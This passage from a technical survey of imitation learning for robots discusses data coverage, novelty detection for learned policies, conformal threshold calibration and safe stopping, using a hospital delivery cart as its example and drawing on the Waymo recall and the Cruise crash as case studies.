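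Foster and colleagues found that DAgger's advantage over cloning also disappears in general when the policy uses the same network at every step. DAgger's guarantee is then μH log|Π|/N, which is no better than cloning's. Without further assumptions, no other interactive method can improve on cloning either.

But that comparison counts runs, and each DAgger run takes 20 answers from a porter. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) counts answers instead. Its method gets the demonstrator's answer for one randomly chosen state from each run, then updates the policy. The method has a better guarantee than cloning if an answer costs less than R/μ times as much as an ordinary recorded decision, where R is the largest total reward for a run. For the cart, R is 20 and μ is 2, so the limit is ten times. In tests on four simulated robots, the method matched or beat cloning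 on several tasks with half as many labelled states, though it gained less on the easier ones. The demonstrators were trained networks, which respond instantly and never lose track of what is happening, so a porter's answers may cost more.

Corrections also seem to help when the learner can't represent the demonstrator's policy. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested learners that saw less of the situation than their demonstrator. The loss from cloning grew strongly with the length of the run, while DAgger's grew less. Foster and colleagues found little such growth in learners that could represent their demonstrators' policies, so the 2025 paper suggests that errors compound more because the learner can't represent the policy than because it has too little data.

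Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, support the same explanation with a proof. Their method, OVI, asks the demonstrator about states on the learner's own path. It needs a network that can represent the value of the demonstrator's actions, which may be much simpler than the policy itself. They prove that any method using only recorded runs needs stronger assumptions. In simulations averaged over 50 random seeds, OVI beat both cloning and DAgger, with the largest margin when the learner's network was much smaller than the demonstrator's. Under OVI's guarantee, though, halving the permitted loss multiplies the number of questions by 16.

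This evidence favours corrections for the hospital, because the cart sees less than the porters do and most wrong turns waste a minute or two. Ordinary demonstrations would be safer near a stairwell or the isolation ward, because a porter could correct a mistake only after the cart had made it.

### Estimating the chance of an unseen state

The theorems need |S|, which nobody can count for a camera. The *Good–Turing estimate* doesn't need it. Suppose that of the 2,000 recorded decisions, 40 belong to situations that appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the porters' next decision falls in an unrecorded situation, known as the *missing mass*, is

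$$\frac{\text{situations seen exactly once}}{\text{recorded decisions}} = \frac{40}{2{,}000} = 2\%.$$

In *Just Wing It*, Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) explain why this works. If we remove one decision from the record, its situation will be missing from the other 1,999 only if the decision was one of the 40 whose situations appear once. Each removed decision stands in for a new one, so the share of decisions whose situations go missing estimates the chance that a new decision's situation will not be in the record.

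A record that covers 98% of decisions can still leave about a third of deliveries with at least one unseen situation. If the 20 decisions in a delivery were independent, the chance of meeting at least one would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

If camera images are counted literally, every situation would appear only once. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) replaces "the same situation" with "within a distance r". The estimate becomes the share of recorded decisions with no other recorded decision within r. The designer has to choose a distance measure and a value of r so that the shut door counts as new but the poster doesn't.

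Maurer also bounds the error. For 2,000 independent decisions, the root-mean-square error is at most about 6 percentage points, which is large compared with an estimate of 2%. A tighter upper limit comes from counting how many of the latest 1,000 decisions had nothing earlier within r when the porter made them. If there are 20, Maurer's theorem puts the missing mass below 4.9% with 95% confidence. Even then, up to 63% of deliveries could include an unseen state.

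But decisions in the same run aren't independent. If a bed blocks the lift and the porter waits for three decisions, that situation appears three times, so it isn't counted among those that appear once. Pananjady and colleagues give the example of a process that stays in the same state about nine times out of ten and otherwise jumps to one of a vast number of states. The estimated probability of unseen states averages at most 10%, while the true probability is at least 75%. Their correction removes each decision and its neighbours, then checks whether that decision's situation appears in what remains.

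For the cart, it is natural to remove a whole run and check it against the other 99, which also avoids assuming that the 20 decisions are independent. The estimated chance of an unseen state in the next delivery is 10% if the 40 situations seen only once all come from ten unusual runs, and 33% if they are spread over 33 runs. The runs should still be a fair sample of deliveries, because a hundred runs from one quiet week can't show how often the corridors flood in winter.

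These estimates apply to the porters' own path. A cart that departs from it can meet unseen states much more often. If the cart's coverage ratio is at most C, then by definition its chance of an unseen state at a given decision is, on average, at most C times the porters' chance. A quantilizer that draws whole plans from the porters' true policy with q = 0.1 has a ratio of at most 10, so a missing mass of 2% could become 20%. A cart that has drifted to places the porters never go has an infinite ratio, so the estimate gives no limit. The designer can measure the cart's chance of meeting an unseen state directly by supervising some trial deliveries and counting how many of its decisions have no recorded decision within r.

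### What to record next

With a missing mass of 2%, at most about 40 of the 2,000 decisions in the next 100 ordinary runs will be in new situations. The porters' time is better spent on runs chosen to cover situations missing from the record.

Rare conditions that the hospital can foresee are the easiest to add. If the fire door is shut on one delivery in 500, another 100 ordinary runs have only an 18% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would take about 1,500 runs, whereas the hospital can shut the door on purpose and record the condition in one run. If half of all runs are staged, the share of each ordinary state falls by at most half, so its coverage ratio can double at most. That increase is worth accepting to make an infinite ratio finite. The designer should leave staged runs out of the Good–Turing count, which would otherwise treat staged conditions as if they had arisen in ordinary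 use.

Small deliberate disturbances during demonstrations help with steering and other continuous control. Skilled porters never let the cart drift, so a record of their undisturbed runs doesn't show how to bring it back. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) show in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that, for some systems, any learner trained only on undisturbed runs has errors that grow exponentially with the length of the run, even though the demonstrator's data have the best possible ratio of 1. If a steering error grows by 30% at each decision, for example, an error of 1 cm becomes 1.9 m after 20 decisions.

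Their remedy is to add random noise to the demonstrator's commands during some of the runs, so that the data include corrections for small pushes. They prove that this prevents the exponential growth without repeatedly questioning the demonstrator, if the demonstrator can recover from such pushes. On a simulated running robot, it did about as well as more elaborate methods that collect data over several rounds. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than DAgger, whose early policies performed too badly to reach useful states. For the cart, the noise should be a nudge of the wheels in an empty corridor, since a random turn elsewhere could send it into the isolation ward.

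The same paper proves that a learner can do without noise if the machine settles by itself after a disturbance. In that case, the learner predicts several actions at once and carries them out before looking again. But a cart that commits to five moves at a time could be halfway to the fire door before it detects that the door is shut.

For larger mistakes, the porter needs to demonstrate recoveries from the states where the cart itself goes wrong. In the original form of DAgger, control can switch back and forth between person and machine, and *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) reports that this oscillation makes it hard for people to give good corrections. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the person decides when to switch, taking over when the machine enters an unsafe state and handing control back once it is safe. The porter can then record a whole recovery instead of isolated corrections,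 and can stop the cart before it does harm. *Physical AI* cautions that such data help only if the corrections are accurate and cover the failures that matter. If the porter always takes over early, the data will not show how to recover from serious failures.

Suppose the new runs halve the missing mass to 1%, and the cart stays close to the porters' path. If decisions are independent, about 18% of deliveries will still include an unseen state. At 50 deliveries a day, that is about nine in which the cart has to detect that no demonstration applies.

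## Detecting that no demonstration applies

A *novelty detector* computes a score that should rise as the cart's situation departs from the record, and it counts the situation as unseen when the score exceeds a threshold. The cart computes the score before each decision from its policy's inputs, and sometimes also from the actions the policy proposes. Designers rarely have examples of the unseen states they worry about, so most detectors learn from ordinary runs alone. Designers have a sound method for choosing the threshold, but it controls only false alarms. The choice of score determines whether the detector responds to the shut fire door.

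### What the scores compute

The most direct score is the distance from the present state to the nearest recorded one. Raw pixels are a poor basis for measuring it, as the poster and the shut door show, so designers compare *features*, the numbers that a trained network computes from an image. PCA-kmeans, a common baseline, compresses the features, sorts the recorded states into clusters and takes the distance to the nearest cluster centre. The result depends on which differences the features preserve. A network trained only to steer down open corridors may give a grey door and a grey wall almost the same features. Features can also preserve differences that don't matter. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) found that PCA-kmeans raised alarms in 76% of successful robot runs.

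A density model estimates how probable the current state is, given the recorded ones. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a density score called logpZO. It uses a *flow*, a network that converts the features of recorded states into random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. The detector runs a new state through the flow to get a vector z, then computes the score as ‖z‖², the squared distance of z from the centre of the noise. Unfamiliar states should score higher than recorded ones.

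Unfamiliar states sometimes land closer to the centre of the noise distribution than ordinary ones. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) warns that flows often rate anomalous images as more likely than normal ones. This can happen because the most probable point is the centre, where the score is zero. If z has 500 components, an ordinary state scores about 500 and almost never below 400. A state near the centre is therefore extremely unusual, yet its score is close to the lowest possible. A blank grey door, with less detail than any corridor, could be such a state.

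Disagreement among policies is another signal. The designer trains several policies on the same demonstrations, starting from different random weights, and measures how much their actions differ. The cautious imitator relies on the same idea, and here too the policies may all make the same mistake. Running several networks also takes a lot of computation. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, trained three policies for each task of a surgical robot, then covered the camera images with simulated drops of blood. Disagreement among the three policies revealed only 3 of the 40 resulting failures.

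Other scores use the error of a network trained only on recorded states. An *autoencoder* is trained to compress an image and reconstruct it, and the score is the reconstruction error. In *random network distillation* (RND), a frozen network g with random weights turns each state into arbitrary numbers. A second network f is trained to predict those numbers in recorded states, and the score for a state s is ‖f(s) − g(s)‖. This error should be large in states unlike those f was trained on.

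These scores fail when the network generalises too well. An autoencoder that has learned to reconstruct images of corridors may also reconstruct a shut door accurately. Rolland and colleagues tested an autoencoder on ten household and industrial tasks, and an anomalous video frame scored higher than a normal one 49.9% of the time, which is no better than chance. Prediction errors can also be large when nothing unusual has happened. If porters turn either way at a junction, a network that predicts a single next image will often be wrong.

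A detector can also look for inconsistency in the policy's plans. Many robot policies plan several actions, carry out the first few and plan again. If the cart plans eight moves and carries out two before planning again, the two plans overlap by six moves. To compute a score called STAC, the detector samples many plans each time and measures how far the distribution of the overlapping moves has changed. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes STAC as a detector of erratic failures. STAC misses failures in which the robot stalls or drifts away while its plans stay consistent.

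Römer and colleagues found that STAC tends to react when a policy is choosing between two good options, so they use the entropy of the sampled actions instead. Suppose the cart samples ten steering commands on a scale where 0 is straight on and −1 is hard left. If five are 0 and five are −1, the entropy is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the ten are spread evenly from 0 to −1, each in its own interval, the entropy is log 10, or 2.3 nats. Entropy is therefore lower for a choice between two known routes than for general uncertainty. Variance ranks them the wrong way round, at 0.25 for the two routes and 0.10 for the even spread. Both STAC and entropy can stay low when a policy is confidently wrong. This may be common, since the robot that Chen and colleagues tested rarely moved incoherently.

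Finally, a designer can show the scene to a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text, and ask whether the task is going well. Such a model may correctly interpret a shut fire door even if no demonstration includes one. Agia's system, Sentinel, uses STAC to detect erratic behaviour and a vision-language model to detect lack of progress. Together they detected more than 97% of failures across simulated and real tasks. Römer and colleagues object that vision-language models react only once an error is visible, which is too late to prevent it.

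Huang and colleagues compared many of these scores on the same 320 failed and 80 successful runs of a surgical robot. Their own score measures how plausible the current view is, given the preceding views and the movements the policy commanded. The figures below are for a camera on the robot's wrist, except those for the two action-based scores, which use policies with both a wrist camera and a fixed one.

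| Score | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plausibility given earlier views and commands | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Density of the present view (logpZO) | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Random network distillation | 42.2% | 2.5% |
| Disagreement among three policies | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| Entropy of sampled plans | 29.4% | 0% |
| Error in predicting a later view | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| Vision-language model | 17.8% | 16.2% |

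The scores in the first and sixth rows come from the same trained model. The prediction-error score compares the actual view with one predicted view, so it can penalise harmless variation, while the plausibility score allows for many possible outcomes. Camera placement mattered just as much, as the best score's detection rate fell from 95.6% with the wrist camera to 46.2% with the fixed camera. The researchers deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures, and with the wrist camera this score detected 98.7% of those but only 87.8% of the failures that arose naturally. The result for the vision-language model is weak evidence about such models in general, because this one was small, had no training for the task and received one frame per second.

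### Setting the threshold

Most recent detectors set the threshold by *conformal calibration*. Suppose the finished cart makes 99 successful deliveries under supervision. The designer notes the highest score in each delivery and sorts the 99 results from smallest to largest. For N successful runs and a false-alarm target α, the threshold is the score in position

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

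where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and a target of 5%, this is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

Adding the next successful delivery to the ranking shows why this works. If it takes place under the same conditions as the others, its highest score is equally likely to occupy any of the 100 positions. Only positions 96 to 100 set off an alarm, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%. This holds for any score, whatever its distribution. The 5% covers a whole delivery because the ranking uses the highest score from each run. At 50 successful deliveries a day, the hospital should average at most 2.5 false alarms a day.

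A target false-alarm rate of 5% needs at least 19 runs. With exactly 19, the threshold is the largest of their scores. Huang and colleagues calibrated their detectors this way. But the 5% is an average over the sets of runs the designer might have collected. With 19 runs, there is a 14% chance (0.9 to the power of 19) that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%. With 99 runs, that chance falls to about 2.5%.

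Calibration does not limit how often the detector misses an unseen state, because it uses no unseen states. Suppose the designer replaced the score with one random number per delivery. Calibration would still keep false alarms to 5%, but the detector would also flag only 5% of deliveries that meet a shut fire door. Römer and colleagues state the same limit for their own guarantee, which covers how well the detector recognises successes but not failures. They would need data on failures to prove anything about those.

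The limit on false alarms also no longer holds when conditions change. Xu and colleagues calibrated detectors on a robot folding a towel in ordinary conditions, then crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it. In tests like this, some detectors flagged nearly every successful run. Recalibrating in the new conditions helped, but it requires successful runs in those conditions, which a designer can't collect for an unforeseen state.

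If the score normally rises at the lift and falls in straight corridors, a single threshold high enough for the lift can be too loose for the corridors. Xu and colleagues therefore set the threshold at each step to the average score of successful runs at that step, plus a margin wide enough to keep the chosen share of those runs below the threshold throughout. This assumes that runs move at roughly the same pace. If a bed delays the cart for three decisions, the detector will compare the score at the lift with a threshold meant for the corridor beyond it. Rolland and colleagues avoid this by first finding the moment in the demonstrations that best matches the current view.

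### Unusual or about to fail

An unseen state doesn't always lead to failure, and a policy can fail in a familiar state by choosing a bad action. Three recent systems handle this distinction between unfamiliarity and failure in different ways.

Xu and colleagues' FAIL-Detect system treats departure from successful runs as a sign of failure. They tested it on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded towels and cleaned up spills. In some of the simulated runs, they moved the camera up 10 cm partway through. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, on which guessing scores 50%. The best scores for each task averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These scores were picked after the fact, so a designer who has to choose a detection method beforehand should expect lower accuracy.

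logpZO was the most consistent of the scores tested, with the best accuracy in more than half of the 16 simulated comparisons. Of the two existing methods used as baselines, STAC was best in four comparisons and PCA-kmeans in none. STAC also took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 for logpZO, and usually raised its alarm after a successful run would have ended. But the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether its gripper was open, than on the images. A similar detector on the cart could miss the fire door, because the cart's position in front of the door is ordinary.

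FIPER, from Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only when the view is unusual and the policy is also uncertain. It applies RND to the policy's own image features, measures the entropy of the sampled actions, and sums each score over recent steps so that a brief oddity doesn't trigger an alarm. The tests covered five tasks: sorting blocks, stacking blocks, pushing a T-shaped object into place, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 78%, compared with 69% for logpZO, 68% for STAC, 62% for RND applied to actions and 61% for PCA-kmeans. On average, FIPER detected a failure 30% of the way through the time allowed, compared with 35% for logpZO and 42% for STAC. It fell slightly behind a baseline in both block tasks.

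FIPER's main results use a simple time-varying threshold that the conformal guarantee doesn't cover. Römer and colleagues also report results for thresholds that the guarantee covers, and for a version that raises an alarm when either score is high.

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures flagged | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Both scores high | Simple time-varying | 91% | 35% |
| Both scores high | Conformal, time-varying | 72% | 16% |
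| Either score high | Conformal, constant | 93% | 57% |
| Either score high | Simple time-varying | 100% | 95% |

These results average over false-alarm targets from 1% to 10%, so even the conformal version's false-alarm rate exceeded its targets. This is probably because some of the successes were in altered scenes, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The two real tasks also had only ten successful runs each for calibration, and by the formula above, ten runs can't support a target below 1/11, or about 9%.

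Requiring both a strange image and high entropy before raising an alarm is risky for the cart. If its policy consistently outputs the command to drive on at the shut door, the entropy stays low and FIPER raises no alarm, however strange the image. Römer and colleagues found both signs in most of their failures, but they studied policies trained for a single task, and larger robot models often fail with smooth, familiar movements. Where a failure could endanger people, they suggest raising an alarm on either sign, though this caused many more false alarms in their tests.

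FIDeL, from Rolland and colleagues, first detects anything unusual and then filters out changes that seem harmless, such as a fly landing on a table or an object shifting slightly in the background. A robot that stopped for every such change would get little done. FIDeL divides the image into patches and compares their features with the average and spread in the demonstrations. If enough patches exceed their conformal thresholds, a vision-language model receives a description of the task, a picture from a matching demonstration, the current picture and a map of the unusual areas, and classifies the change as harmless or a failure.

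Rolland and colleagues built the BotFails collection for these tests, with ten tasks such as making coffee and sorting screws. People steered the robot through harmless anomalies and real failures. The team also recorded a learned policy doing a soldering task. The detector scored an anomalous frame above a normal one 70.5% of the time on BotFails and 86.7% on soldering, compared with 65.2% and 82.6% for logpZO, the next best method. STAC requires a policy's plans, so the team could test it only on soldering, where it scored 53.6% on the same measure.

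The filter addresses a separate problem, false alarms from harmless anomalies. When the researchers counted these anomalies as normal, the share of normal soldering frames that the unfiltered detector left unflagged fell by 23 percentage points. The filter recovered much of this loss, although it also dismissed a few real failures. The full system detected 85.8% of failure frames and left 74.8% of the other frames unflagged. On BotFails, it improved accuracy by about 17% over existing systems. These figures count single frames, whereas those for FAIL-Detect and FIPER count whole runs. If a quarter of harmless frames set off an alarm, few complete runs would pass without one.

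All three systems define failure as failing the task, which isn't quite the definition the hospital needs. A cart that forces its way through a fire door and delivers the medicine on time has succeeded at its task, so a filter based only on task success could dismiss the alarm. The designer could instead base the filter on whether the change would alter what a porter does. It would then dismiss the alarm for the poster but keep the one for the shut door. None of the three studies tested this criterion.

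### States that look familiar

Some of the hardest unseen states to detect look just like recorded ones. In one test, Huang and colleagues froze the robot's camera so that it repeated an earlier picture. Each frame was an ordinary view, and RND, entropy, disagreement among policies and the vision-language model each missed all ten failures. logpZO caught one with the wrist camera. Their own score, which also takes the policy's commands as input, caught nine because the commanded movements should have changed the view. Without the commands, it caught only two. They note that a dedicated check could detect a simple fault like this, but the designer would have to anticipate it.

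There is a general limit here. Let P be the distribution of the detector's inputs in ordinary use and Q their distribution in some kind of unseen state. For any detector,

$$\Pr_Q(\text{alarm}) \;\le\; \Pr_P(\text{alarm}) + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

where TV is total variation, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the porters avoid a corridor during operations, but the cart's camera shows the same empty corridor either way. TV is then zero, and a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate detects 5% of these cases. If one case in ten leaves a visible trace that never appears otherwise, TV is 0.1 and the detector can detect at most 15%. More runs can't raise this limit, but a signal from the operating theatre could.

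Even when the inputs differ, a learner can't tell from ordinary runs which differences to expect. Two hospitals could have identical records, all made with the fire doors open, even though one has solid doors and the other has glass ones. The same training would produce the same detector for both. If that detector accepts a view of the corridor through glass, it will miss every shut door in the hospital with glass doors, and nothing in the records could have revealed the problem. More generally, any detector will miss an unseen state that produces only inputs it accepts. Guaranteeing that a detector catches every unseen state therefore requires examples of such states or an assumption about what they will look like.

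A detector also needs some memory of the run to detect events that happen in the wrong order. Rolland and colleagues point out that FIDeL may miss a robot pressing buttons in the wrong sequence, since each individual picture looks normal. The cart could likewise visit two wards in the wrong order without passing through an unusual state.

A low score also doesn't prove that the policy works in the present state, or that the designer meant the cart to operate there. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish what is unfamiliar to a model from what lies outside the conditions its designers planned for. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside those conditions. A rare European sign is within them, but the model may have had too few examples to learn it. The model may also fail to learn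 a sign because of how it was trained. If that sign appears often in the training data, a score that compares images with the data would be unlikely to flag it. For the same reason, adding runs with the fire door shut could silence the alarm before the policy has learned to stop.

### Waymo's construction-zone recall

In spring 2026, driverless taxis from the US company Waymo repeatedly drove into closed sections of freeway. Because these cars combine learned and engineered parts, the incidents are evidence about detection and fallback but not about any single constraint on a policy.

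*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in July, describes six events in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19, in which cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and in June decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless freeway travel.

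Construction zones are common, and Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) put the fleet's total at well over 100 million driverless miles. But *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* (Parks, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway rides only since November 2025. Experience on city streets may have done little to prepare its cars for closed freeways. A closed lane also looks much like an open one, with the same surface and markings. A few cones or a sign take up little of the image but completely change what a driver should do.

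Two parts of Waymo's system might help it detect that no demonstration applies, but both have limits. One is a vision-language model for rare scenes, such as Waymo's example of a burning vehicle beside lanes that are physically clear. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that such models are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness, so they only provide hints to the rest of the system. The other is a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. But a path between two cones can be physically clear, and the system can apply the law about closed lanes only if it recognises that the lane is closed.

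Besides problems with recognition, the recall report cites software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. It doesn't state how many of the Bay Area events had this cause. In principle, though, a car could detect the cones and still drive between them because its software ranked another hazard as worse, and better novelty scores would not prevent that.

The new software addresses both causes, and it also slows the car when it detects a possible construction zone. Slowing down for a nonexistent zone is a much less serious mistake than stopping on a freeway, so the car can slow down on weaker evidence. The right threshold for an alarm therefore depends on what the agent does in response.

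## Stopping, default actions and returning to known states

Once the detector has flagged the shut fire door, the cart needs a response that doesn't depend on its policy's extrapolation. Without help from a person, it can stop, take a cautious action that training has built into the network, or return to a part of the hospital that the demonstrations covered. No porter demonstrated any of these responses at that door, so the designer has to justify each one with knowledge from outside the 100 runs.

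### When stopping is safe

The demonstrations show the cart neither stopping at the shut door nor driving on. Stopping is safe if the cart can stop from its current speed and position, does no harm where it stands, and stays harmless while people and machines move around it.

At 1.2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second every second, the cart travels 0.72 m after it starts braking. If the detector takes half a second to respond, the cart travels another 0.6 m first, so it has to recognise the door from at least 1.32 m away to stop in time.

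A legged robot may be unable to stop at all by freezing. In mid-stride its weight is moving past the foot on the ground, and if its joints lock at that moment, it falls over. In the simplest model of walking, a robot with speed v and its centre of mass at height h can come to rest only if it puts its next foot a distance

$$v\sqrt{h/g}$$

ahead of that centre, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 metre per second and a height of 0.9 m, this is about 30 cm. The robot therefore needs one more well-placed step before it can stand still, and it has to take that step in a state where nobody trusts its policy.

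How long the cart stands there also matters. Suppose a parked cart causes serious harm with probability r per minute, somebody takes T minutes to fetch it, and carrying on would cause equally serious harm with probability p. When these probabilities are small, stopping is safer if rT < p. In an ordinary corridor r might be one in 100,000, so a ten-minute wait carries a risk of one in 10,000. If carrying on carries a risk of one in 1,000, the cart should stop. During a real fire, a cart across an escape route might have an r of one in 1,000, and the same wait would be ten times as dangerous as carrying on. The hospital has to get these numbers from its fire officer, because the porters' runs include no parked carts or fires.

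The car industry's term for the stopped state, *minimal risk condition*, obscures this comparison. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the standard definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest available risk. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has pressed for four years to add a minimum standard to the definition. Smith's example in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* is a car that pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not.

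Regulators are still working on rules for where automated vehicles should stop. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. In April, the engineering body SAE had commented in *ADS* (2026) that the draft neither defined an unsafe place to stop nor required companies to report a stop in one. A companion proposal, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would clarify that automated vehicles must aim to stop in a safe location.

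### The Cruise car that pulled over

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, struck her at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped with her underneath. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

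Cruise had designed this movement as a safety measure. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software chose between pulling over and staying put, depending on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. If a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of the car, the software could pull over when it should have stayed put.

The engineering firm Exponent traced the error in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The software located the impact from sensor tracking just before contact, when the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected only the woman's raised leg. The software classified the contact as a side impact, which called for a milder response than a frontal one. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have counted as pulled over, but the software rejected the spot because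 a lane edge was mislabelled on its map.

Exponent found that the software, when choosing a response, treated any struck object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so failing to recognise her as a pedestrian did not cause the car to drive forward. The car detected an impact and had a fallback ready, but choosing the right fallback required an accurate picture of the collision, and the collision had blocked the sensors. A rule such as "after any impact with a possible person, stay where you are" would have needed much less information. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

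Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision. Cruise's remote assistants connected within five seconds, but the car was already dragging the woman. It stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software registered as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that moved off so quickly.

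Cruise responded with a software update that would have kept the car stationary. The company estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in 5 million miles is between 5% and 39%, so road testing would probably not have revealed the fault.

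In its summary of the recall, NHTSA (2023) warned that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. But stopping can also be dangerous. The following year, Cruise recalled 1,194 vehicles that could brake without warning when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, which can cause a crash (*Software may cause unexpected braking*, 2024).

### When every car stops at once

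A single stopped car is usually a nuisance, but a fleet reacting to the same event can block traffic across a city. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, instructed the cars to pull over and park, and began giving them information about power cuts so that they would hesitate less.

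Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts the local fleet at about 1,000 cars and warns that hundreds of stopped cars could obstruct rescuers after an earthquake or fire. Smith noticed that some of the stopped cars were blocking others, so freeing one might require moving another first.

On March 31, 2026, a suspected system failure stopped at least 100 driverless taxis in the middle of roads in Wuhan, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Police reported no injuries, but Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) describes minor collisions and passengers stranded on an expressway. GDN Online adds that heavy traffic made some passengers reluctant to get out. Moon's *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (2026) reports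 that by July 2026 the US regulator had identified a pattern of such interference and was demanding that manufacturers solve it.

The hospital could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If it runs ten carts and a fire drill shuts every door, all ten stop at once. One stopped cart may leave room for a trolley to pass, but three in a row may fill the corridor. The designer therefore has to check that the whole fleet can stop safely during the events most likely to stop it.

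### A cautious answer built into the network

A network can also have a built-in fallback, with no separate detector. Kang and colleagues found in 2023 that networks often drift towards one constant answer on unfamiliar inputs. This is roughly the answer that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored the input, so they realised that a designer can choose it by changing the loss.

They demonstrated this with image and text classifiers that could decline to answer. Instead of predicting a label directly, the network predicts a reward for every option. A correct label earns 1, a wrong one −4, and abstaining 0. The system then takes the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common labels, the average reward for any one label is

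$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5,$$

so a network that has drifted all the way to its averages abstains. On familiar inputs it answers whenever it gives a label a probability p above 80%, because p − 4(1 − p) is then positive.

For the cart, the designer could add "stop and stay put" as a sixth option worth 0, and score each of the other five 1 if it matches the porter's action and −4 if it doesn't. Porters drove on in 70% of recorded decisions, so driving on would average 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5, and a cart that has drifted completely would stop. If the porters had driven on 85% of the time, the average would be +0.25, and the same cart would drive at the door. The default is cautious only if the penalty for a wrong action exceeds p/(1 − p), where p is now the share of the most common action. This threshold is 2.3 for a share of 70% and 19 for 95%. A high penalty also makes the cart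 stop more often in ordinary corridors, wherever the porters' choice was hard to predict.

Partial drift may not be enough to stop the cart. Suppose the network usually outputs +0.5 for driving on in that corridor, and the shut door moves the output part of the way towards −0.5. The cart stops only if the output moves more than halfway. A door that looks much like a grey wall could leave the output close to its usual value.

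Kang and colleagues reported surprisingly good results from this method on unfamiliar inputs, though they were not trying to build the best possible abstaining classifier. In 2024, Kang and other colleagues described a related effect in language models. On unfamiliar questions, a fine-tuned model tended to give the kind of answer that its fine-tuning examples had paired with questions beyond its knowledge. If those questions were paired with "I don't know", the model tended to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" too.

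These results are old, and the networks in the 2023 study were small by current standards. More recent robot controllers don't reliably drift to a neutral output. The two that He and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tested mostly repeated familiar movements. Neither controller could abstain, so these experiments don't test the cautious default itself, but they suggest that an altered scene can leave a robot's output far from any average. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully say when the drift occurs. A built-in default takes little effort to include and may catch states that a detector misses, but the designer can't rely on it.

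### Training the policy to find its way back

Some offline reinforcement learning methods train the policy to return to recorded states. They take a recorded state s, add random noise to get a nearby state ŝ, and train the policy to choose an action at ŝ that leads back to where the demonstrator would have gone from s.

In the method called SDC, as Mao and colleagues describe it, two models learned from the record make this possible. The dynamics model M predicts the next state after an action, and N predicts where the demonstrator goes next from s. Training then minimises

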